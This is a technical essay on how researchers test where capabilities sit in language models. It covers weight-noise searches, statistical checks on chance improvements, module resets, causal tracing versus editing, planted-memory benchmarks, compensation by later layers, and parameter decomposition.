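A second result from Zhang and colleagues doesn't depend on that test. They merged the information from 500 noisy copies into a single change to the weights, refined it with further rounds of search, and raised average accuracy from 41.9% to 50.0%. The improved model answers each question once, so voting can't explain the gain. This shows that some nearby weight settings are better, but not which part of the network makes them better.

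### Internal states that bring out an ability

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose that random noise can improve performance because the model already has the ability and the noise only has to activate it. They froze the weights of 18 models and trained one vector per layer, added to the residual stream at every position. These vectors are the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original weights.

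Across 17 tasks, these vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with about 100 times as many trainable parameters, reached 74.5%. The vectors failed on rules, such as the number of vowels in the input modulo three, that a simple classifier also couldn't read from the intact model's activations.

Gröger and colleagues use the term "actualizing region" for the internal states that bring out an ability. They measured the width of a region by scaling and rotating the trained vectors. In the median case, at least half the gain remained when the vectors were scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times their trained length, or rotated by up to 50 degrees. On this account, a random perturbation helps if it pushes the model into the region, and solution density reflects how wide the region is.

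The experiment covered nine behaviours, including answering in French, writing bullet points and copying the input. For each noise scale, the search generated 300 noisy copies, scored them on 32 items, and retested the best 20 on 64 new items. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and gained at least ten points on the retest. The search found experts for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs in the quarter with the widest regions and for none in the quarter with the narrowest.

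Width is only part of the explanation. Its correlation with the share of experts was 0.43 across the eight models where the search found any experts and 0.27 across all 18. The search found experts in only 12 of 162 pairs.

On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had experts. Experts made up 87% of the retested copies of Qwen2.5 3B but only 12% of those of the much larger Qwen3.6 27B, so density doesn't simply rise with size across model families. A strong model's score may also already be too high to gain ten points.

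### What a count depends on

The count depends on the noise scale, because very weak noise changes too few answers to produce a gain and very strong noise ruins the model. A fixed scale of 0.001 also disrupts a small model with a narrow basin more than a larger model, so part of the growth in density with model size may come from the noise doing less harm.

The distribution of the noise matters too. Yoshihara and Hamade scaled it separately for each weight matrix, based on the matrix's role and the layer's sensitivity. This produced more high-scoring copies than noise of a single scale on GSM8K, but fewer on Countdown. The vote was more accurate on both tasks, so a higher density of good copies doesn't guarantee a better ensemble.

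The same margin represents a different share of a model's errors depending on its base score. Qwen2.5 3B scores about 80% on GSM8K and 10% on Countdown, so a gain of five points removes a quarter of its errors on GSM8K but only about one in 18 on Countdown.

Some improvements only fix the format of an answer that was already right. Gan and Isola classified the corrections RandOpt made to Qwen2.5 3B's answers on GSM8K, using a strict grader that required the answer after a particular mark. RandOpt fixed the format of a right answer on 19.0% of the questions and replaced a wrong answer on 12.3%, so about 60% of the corrections were to format. These figures imply that the intact model scored about 56% with this grader, while the main results list it at 79.8%.

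As with BoolQ, a model may also get its score just by always giving the most common answer. In Dufour and colleagues' larger comparison, Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 6.3% to 31.9% on the chemistry task, both with noise in the weights and with output biases. A program that always names the most common reaction type would also score 31.9%.

### Improvements that arise by chance

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a perturbation changes whether 20 of the answers are correct. It has no real effect on the ability, so each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A net gain of at least 10 questions, or five points, requires at least 15 gains among the 20 changes:

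P = Σ<sub>k=15</sub><sup>20</sup> C(20, *k*) / 2<sup>20</sup> = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 20 changes. Out of 1,000 such perturbations, about 21 will appear to improve the task by five points or more. The number depends strongly on the margin and the size of the test:

| Margin | 200 questions, 20 changed answers | 1,000 questions, 100 changed answers |
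|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 588 | 540 |
| 2 points | 252 | 28 |
| 5 points | 21 | 0.0003 |

Each entry is the expected number of false improvements among 1,000 useless perturbations. At a margin of zero, more than half of these perturbations count as improvements, because ties are included. Gan and Isola report shares of 64% and 60% for the 32B model, which are not far above this level. A rise from almost nothing to about 60% is roughly what one would see if the noise only stopped doing harm as models grew. Counts at larger margins on large tests are better evidence of real improvements.

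A chance error in the original model's score can distort the whole count, because every copy is compared with that score. If the score were two points too low in the example, 12 of the 20 changes would be gains on average. The chance of an apparent five-point gain would rise from 2.1% to 12.6%, giving about 126 false improvements instead of 21. Testing the original on more questions reduces this error, as does repeating its test if the answers are sampled at random, but testing more copies does not.

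The average gain can also be small even when many perturbations improve a task. In OLMo 3 7B, Dufour and colleagues perturbed single matrices in the first layer, and for most of these matrices, 92–98% of the perturbed copies beat the original on the selection questions. On 200 other Countdown questions, copies with random noise in all their weights averaged 69.4%, 1.7 points above the original.

### Retesting and confidence intervals

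Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours copies that scored well partly by luck. In the same OLMo experiments, the best copy gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones.

In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) ranked 200 perturbed versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B by their selection scores on 200 GSM8K questions. Over most of the ranking, versions with higher selection scores also had higher test accuracy. The selection score stopped being useful among the best versions, where it rose from about 80% to 88% while test accuracy stayed near 68%.

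On MATH-500, the best of 1,000 noisy copies beat the original on the selection questions (63.3% against 58.0%) but did worse on the test (39.8% against 41.0%). Using more selection questions makes this kind of mistaken choice less likely. When Cendra and colleagues used 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 on GSM8K, the worst of nine runs improved from 68.2% to 70.6% and the best from 71.0% to 73.5%.

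A retest on new questions removes most false improvements. Each of the 21 in the example has a 2.1% chance of passing again on another 200 questions, so on average fewer than one passes. The retest also rejects about half of the copies whose true gain is exactly five points, so the count is conservative.

Small retests are less reliable. On the 64 items that Gröger and colleagues used, a ten-point gain requires a net gain of at least seven correct answers. A perturbation that changes 13 answers at random will gain that much 4.6% of the time. In ten of their 18 models, the share of experts on GSM8K was 3% or less, so chance alone may explain it.

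A confidence interval shows how uncertain a single gain is. With *b* gains and *c* losses on *n* questions, the change in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

A copy with 15 gains and 5 losses on 200 questions improves by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.2 and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 9.3. The interval excludes zero, but this copy could easily be one of the 21 that improved this much by chance. An ordinary interval is valid for a copy chosen before the test, but not for the best of 1,000. Allowing for 1,000 comparisons requires about four standard errors on each side, which widens the interval to between −4 and 14 points.

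Calculating the interval from new questions is simpler. Zhang and colleagues test a merged change to the weights on questions they didn't use to build it, and accept the change only if the lower end of the interval for the gain is above zero.

### Why an exact count gives no address

Even with unlimited questions and perturbations, solution density wouldn't show where in the network an ability is. Take a smooth score, such as the average log-probability of the right answer, and noise weak enough that

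*s*(*θ* + *ε*) ≈ *s*(*θ*) + Σ<sub>i</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub>*ε*<sub>i</sub>

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the score changes with weight *i*. The sum is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub>²). The density is therefore

*δ*(*m*) = 1 − Φ(*m* / (*σ*‖*g*‖))

and depends on the rates only through ‖*g*‖. Suppose that in one network the score depends on a single weight, with a rate of 10. In another it depends on 100 weights spread over every layer, each with a rate of 1. In both networks ‖*g*‖ is 10, so they have the same density at every margin and noise scale, although the ability is concentrated in one and spread out in the other.

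Spectral discordance has the same limitation. Under this approximation, the correlation between two tasks' true scores is the cosine of the angle between their lists of rates. This is zero when the tasks depend on different weights, as with rates of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also when both tasks depend equally on the same two weights, as with rates of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Specialised perturbations are therefore no evidence that the tasks' capabilities are stored in different places.

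As with damage, finding evidence of where a capability is located would require adding noise to one part of the network at a time and comparing the effects across tasks, while keeping the amount of disturbance to the output the same.

Random changes that improve a task could be far from the weights that provide the ability. Random output biases, combined with selection and a vote, raised OLMo's accuracy on Countdown by 24 points, although the biases contain no arithmetic.

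## Testing whether a part stores a capability or only supports it

Suppose removing one attention head makes a model fail only questions about capital cities, and removing random heads has no such effect. The head's weights may store facts such as Lima being the capital of Peru. The head may also retrieve those facts from MLP blocks, or only help the model put the answer in the form the test requires.

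A researcher can usually detect a formatting role by asking the same questions in another format. Storage and access are harder to separate, because the model fails whether the information is gone or only unreachable. If a small repair that contains none of the missing answers restores them, the removed part only gave access to them. Gromov and colleagues probably made a repair of this kind when they restored most of Llama 2 70B's lost MMLU accuracy by training it on web text.

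### What returns after a reset

Peng and colleagues trained a small transformer on random sequences and graph search. Every knockout destroyed both abilities, so the researchers measured how well each one recovered.

The transformer has 25 million parameters in eight layers. It learned 196,000 sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it could predict them only by memorising them. It also learned breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level. On new graphs, it listed all the edges of the search correctly 93% of the time.

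Memory can be measured in bits here. A model that guesses needs log<sub>2</sub> 2048 = 11 bits for each of the 63 tokens after the first, or 693 bits per sequence. The memory is the number of bits the model saves compared with guessing:

memory = Σ<sub>x</sub> max{0, 693 + Σ<sub>t</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>)}

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The trained model held about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 90 million of the 136 million bits in the sequences.

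Peng and colleagues then froze everything except one type of module and trained that module on depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before backing up. They did this once with only the new task and once with 1% of the old sequences mixed in, which they call replay:

| Matrices updated | Accuracy on the new search | Memory kept | Memory kept with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 91.2% | 54% | 80% |
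| Value and output | 91.2% | 19% | 76% |
| MLP | 90.5% | 28% | 56% |

Without replay, updating the value and output matrices did the most harm to the old memory, as one would expect if they stored it, but with replay, updating the MLP matrices did the most harm. Since the replayed 1% of the random sequences contains no information about the other 99%, the researchers infer that the value and output matrices mainly give access to the memory. But the replay took place during the new training, so it may have prevented damage instead of repairing it.

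A reset test avoids this ambiguity, because the damage comes first:

1. Train a model on random sequences only.
2. Set one type of module back to random values.
3. Retrain the whole model on 10% of the sequences.
4. Measure its memory for the other 90%, which it hasn't seen since the reset.

Any memory that returns for those 90% must have survived in the modules that weren't reset. The table shows how much returned at best, for three amounts of memorised material:

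| Amount memorised | MLP reset | Query and key reset | Value and output reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of what the query and key matrices can hold | 0.00% | 42% | 35% |
| 75% of what the MLP matrices can hold | 0.02% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times what the whole model can hold | 0.26% | about 1.8% | about 1.8% |

The first row is the best evidence. The query and key matrices could have held all of this material, yet none of it survived resetting the MLP blocks, while a good part survived resetting the attention matrices. This suggests that the model stores sequences in its MLP blocks when they have room, and that the attention matrices help it read them. In the last row, the small recovery after an MLP reset suggests that the attention matrices store some sequences once the MLP blocks are full.

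The test is less informative at heavier loads, because hardly anything returns after any reset. The size of the reset part may also affect the result. The MLP matrices have 15.7 million weights and each attention pair has 4.2 million, so resetting the MLP blocks erases almost four times as many weights as resetting an attention pair.

Graph search can't be tested in quite the same way because the skill applies to every graph, so any examples used for retraining also teach it again. All the models eventually returned to near-perfect accuracy, so Peng and colleagues compared how fast they recovered. The models recovered fastest after an MLP reset, more slowly after a reset of the value and output matrices, more slowly still after a reset of the query and key matrices, and slowest after a reset of all four attention matrices together. Resetting a random part of the MLP blocks with as many weights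 as one pair of attention matrices left most of the skill intact.

Speed of recovery supports a weaker claim than the memory test. It shows that the attention matrices contained either more of what the model needed for searching or something that takes longer to relearn. The same limit applies to arithmetic and programming, because a researcher can't withhold 90% of the skill while retraining the other 10%.

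### The same question in Qwen

Peng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a pretrained language model. They trained one type of module to predict the output of short programs and measured how many factual questions the model could still answer, out of those it had answered correctly before. In a separate experiment, they taught it about 15,000 facts it didn't know:

| Matrices updated | Program outputs predicted | Old factual answers kept | New facts learned |
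|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 29.4% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| Value and output | 29.2% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 6.8% | 92.2% |

As in the small transformer, training the query and key matrices taught the model the procedure as well as training the value and output matrices did, and did much less harm to old knowledge. Updating the MLPs was by far the best way to add facts.

In the small transformer without replay, updating the value and output matrices erased more memory than updating the MLP matrices, whereas in Qwen the MLP updates erased more. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks draw on stored knowledge and so act as a kind of replay, which protects access but not storage. Size may also contribute to the difference, because Qwen's MLP blocks have far more weights than its attention matrices and this experiment had no size-matched control.

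The Qwen experiments updated modules but didn't reset them. They show which modules can learn new facts and which updates harm old ones, but give less direct evidence about where Qwen stored its facts beforehand.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

If a model stores a fact in a certain layer, one would expect that layer to be the best place to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could produce correctly.

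To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a university, so that the model no longer gave its location. Then they restored the undamaged MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at one position and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

tracing effect = (*p*<sub>restored</sub> − *p*<sub>noised</sub>) / (*p*<sub>intact</sub> − *p*<sub>noised</sub>)

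where *p* is the probability of the true answer. To change the fact, they used ROME, an editing method that adjusts the down matrix of one MLP block until the model gives a chosen false answer.

Knowing where tracing located a fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was near zero.

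ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the editing task used the same noisy input as the tracing.

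The researchers suggest that a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In that case, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there before the edit. A failed edit wouldn't show that the fact is absent, either. Similarly, selectively training super weights worked poorly, even though the model couldn't do without them.

Causal tracing still finds where the activations carry information about the answer while the model processes a sentence, but Hase and colleagues argue that locating this information is a different problem from choosing which weights to change. They tested only short English statements of fact, and the larger of their two models had six billion parameters, so the results could differ for longer texts or larger models.

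### Planting information in known weights

Nobody knows where GPT-J stores the location of a university, so a localisation method can't be checked against a known answer. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one method to check another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. Researchers can create a known answer by first choosing a storage location and then training the model to store something new there.

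Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons and trained only the weights that carry those neurons' output to the residual stream, until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested whether five localisation methods could identify those neurons.

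The best method, Hard Concrete, learns a mask over all neurons at once, scaling each neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1. It adjusts these numbers to switch off as many neurons as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence. In one test, the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select 0.5% of all neurons. It found more than 80% of the neurons that stored the sentence in three of four models, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

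Chang and colleagues also tested passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, by removing the neurons each method named. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing 0.5% of the neurons had these effects on the share of tokens recited correctly:

| Method | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points |
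| Random neurons | −0.2 points | −0.1 points |

The more thoroughly a method erased the target passage, the more it damaged the model's memory of other passages, often related ones. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons identified for one postal address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses. Either the method included some wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for several addresses, and the test doesn't show which.

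The experiment also suggests that such a memory is spread across many layers. Chang and colleagues removed the same number of GPT-2 XL neurons either from one layer or from 47 layers. Spreading the removals out erased the target passage far more effectively. The one exception was the first layer, where removing neurons erased the target but also badly damaged the other passages. A search for a single critical layer would therefore miss most of what the model uses to recite a passage.

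Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which suggests that a method's success with planted sentences is some evidence of how well it works on natural memories. But each model learned one planted sentence in isolation, and training a few neurons until they can produce a whole sentence may leave stronger traces than ordinary learning does.

Boglioni and colleagues made the planting more realistic. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all weights. The models kept their general abilities and could answer questions about many of the invented people.

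The researchers then used three unlearning methods to try to remove the details of some groups, and measured whether the methods had changed the weights that stored those details. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that stored the details gets a higher change score than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the methods did much better than chance. The best, SimNPO, reached 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that had been given the correct weights.

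That method, the oracle, scored 0.915, as expected, because it was allowed to change nothing else. In a second test, the researchers retrained the models on other people's details and counted how many of the removed addresses came back. The fewest came back after the oracle's edits. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO resisted the retraining as well as the oracle did, so removing information from the right weights isn't always necessary to keep it from returning.

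The 0.515 figure may not hold for localisation in general, because in these models the information sits in single weights scattered at random over most of the network. Two of the three methods can change only whole components they have selected as relevant, so they couldn't have matched that layout even with perfect information. The result still shows that a model can stop giving an answer when most of the changed weights didn't store it. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues that extends the finding on editing to unlearning, where success didn't depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods had selected.

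### When later layers repair the damage

Knockouts can also make an important part look unimportant, because the rest of the network may compensate for the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a DeepMind Chinchilla model with seven billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that each require a fact.

The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the most probable next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disturb later layers.

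Later layers were compensating for the loss. In one example, removing the output of the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute much more than usual. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most probable token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was missing. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 10 units would then appear to contribute only 3 in a knockout study.

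McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that the same null result can have two causes. In the model, one part contributes *x*, which normally equals *u*, and a later part adds *f*, so the output is *y* = *x* + *f*.

- If *f* = −*x*, the later part always cancels the first one, and *y* is always zero.
- If *f* is 0 when *x* is intact and *u* when *x* is missing, the later part is a backup, and *y* is always *u*.

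Removing *x* can leave the output unchanged either because *x* never affected it or because *x* normally supplied all of it and a later part takes over when *x* is gone. A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing what the later part does before and after the removal.

Earlier researchers suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the model at random. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain its backups. Their causes are still uncertain.

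Some of the response may not be repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors that consecutive layers add to the residual stream pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

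When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer therefore also removes that correction, so the net loss is smaller than one would expect from the layer's output.

Repair can also distort comparisons between tasks. Suppose arithmetic and recalling capitals depend equally on one part, but a later layer can compensate for its loss only when the model recalls capitals. Knocking out the part would then harm only arithmetic, so the part would look specific to arithmetic. Removing it together with its likely backups would harm both tasks and reveal the mistake.

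### Crossed deficits without separate modules

David Plaut's 1995 reading network, in which damage produced a double dissociation without separate modules, built on his earlier work with Tim Shallice. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) modelled patients who misread words as others with similar meanings, such as "river" as "ocean". These patients usually read concrete words better than abstract ones, but at least one known patient read abstract words better.

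Their network turned spelling into meaning in two stages. Feed-forward connections produced a rough pattern of semantic features, and recurrent connections then pulled this pattern toward the nearest meaning the network had learned. The many features of a concrete word support one another during this clean-up, so the network recovers more concrete words than abstract ones when the rough pattern is damaged. For the same reason, concrete words are impaired more when the clean-up is damaged. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that standard neuropsychological reasoning would take these opposite deficits as evidence of separate modules.

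A difference in degree is enough. In an invented example, concrete words get 40% of their support from the feed-forward connections and 60% from the recurrent ones, and abstract words get the reverse.

| Damage | Loss for concrete words | Loss for abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the feed-forward support | 20% | 30% |
| Half of the recurrent support | 30% | 20% |

Abstract and concrete words both use both sets of connections, yet damage to one set impairs abstract words more, and damage to the other impairs concrete words more. In Plaut's later work, damage to either set could leave some networks worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones.

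Peng and colleagues found something similar in how modules learn. The attention matrices were best at learning a new search procedure, while the MLP matrices were best at memorising new sequences. The MLP matrices stored 2.80 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.30 for the value and output matrices and 1.54 for the query and key matrices. They call this pattern a double dissociation, although each task needed every type of module.

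Even a perfect double dissociation, in which each of two lesions eliminates performance on a different task and leaves the other task unaffected, doesn't show where either capability is stored. Both tasks may use the same stored information but reach it through different parts of the network, with each lesion damaging only one of those routes.

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case has to be judged together with other evidence. This seems right for language models, but not discouraging. In the reading network, the lesions correctly showed that the two sets of connections had different functions. The mistake would be to name those functions after the two kinds of words.

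### Three maps that disagree

"Which layer is responsible for this failure?" can have several correct answers. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave five models questions with typing errors, scanning errors or words replaced by others that sound the same. They then compared three maps of the layers:

- **Sensitivity:** how much the errors changed the layer's internal state.
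- **Causal role:** how many failed questions the model got right when the researchers restored the layer's state from the clean text.
- **Repair:** how much accuracy improved when they trained a small adapter in and around the layer.

In the two models where restoring all the layers fixed at least 80% of the failures, a layer's sensitivity and its causal role were strongly negatively correlated (−0.72 to −0.88). In Phi-3.5, restoring the clean state worked best in layers 1 to 8, while failed and solved questions differed most in layers 28 to 32. The pattern for repair differed from both. On GSM8K, adapters in the early layers did the most harm, apparently because they changed the input to every later layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, an adapter in layers 8 to 11 lowered the score by 7.8 points, the worst result of any position, although those layers had looked the most promising on two statistics of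 the intact weights.

This study changed the text and left the weights intact, so it shows where typing errors take effect, not where a model stores its arithmetic. The correlations also rest on little independent evidence, because neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each model's 32 layers count as only three to five separate observations. Restoring an early layer gives all later layers a cleaner input, which may make the causal map overstate the importance of early layers.

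In the repair tests, one version of the adapters lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had enough room to finish its answers. The same adapters at first appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, because the limit on answer length was too short and the grader treated unfinished reasoning as no answer.

### Finding the parts instead of choosing them

All the tests so far use units that someone has chosen, such as heads, layers or neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, which derives the units from the trained weights.

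The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

*W* ≈ Σ<sub>c</sub> *u*<sub>c</sub>*v*<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>

Each term, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction in its input, given by *v*<sub>c</sub>, and writes in one direction, given by *u*<sub>c</sub>. Subcomponents from different matrices can be combined into larger components. Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method searches for one whose components meet four conditions:

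1. They add up to the original weights.
2. As few of them as possible matter for any given input.
3. The components that matter for an input are enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others are present.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The third condition is much stricter than an ordinary knockout test. A component might seem unneeded only because another one cancels its effect or can take its place. So during training, the method searches the components it has marked as unneeded for the combination of full and partial removals that changes the output most. Two components that can replace each other can't both be marked as unneeded, because removing both would change the output.

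The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the subcomponents had recognisable roles. Those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so removing one head at a time would affect only a fraction of each subcomponent. As a further test, the researchers edited some of the weights involved in predicting words for emotions by hand, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

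The method assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and it rewards solutions in which few components are active, so finding sparse components isn't independent evidence that the model is modular. Better evidence is that the components hold up under removals chosen to break them. The model is more than a hundred times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has yet used the method to locate a capability such as mathematics in a model as large as Llama. A component found this way could either store information or only provide access to it, so it would need the same tests as a head or a layer.

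### The checks in order

Each of these checks supports a stronger or different claim about a part whose removal harms a task:

1. **Compare the loss with that from random parts of the same kind and size, and with the task's usual fragility.** If it is clearly larger, the task depends on this part more than on a typical one.
2. **Repeat the knockout with an average in place of zero, and ask the questions in another format.** If the loss remains, the part supplies more than a constant or help with the form of the answer.
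3. **Find another part whose removal has the opposite pattern of effects.** The two tasks then depend on the two parts to different degrees, though they may share both.
4. **Measure how later layers respond to the knockout, and remove likely backups too.** This is most useful when the loss is small. Only if it stays small without the backups is it reasonable to call the part unimportant for the task.
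5. **Plant new information in known weights of the same model and try to find it with the same search method.** Success shows that the method can find information stored in that way. It makes the method's other findings more credible without proving any of them.
6. **Reset the part and retrain the model on items that don't contain the missing answers.** If the answers return, the part gave access to them. If they don't return, but do after resetting other parts of the same size, the claim that this part stored them is justified for that model.

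The last check works best for arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers, that a model can't infer from one another. For a skill such as arithmetic, retraining teaches the skill again, so a slow recovery can show at most that the part had a primary role.
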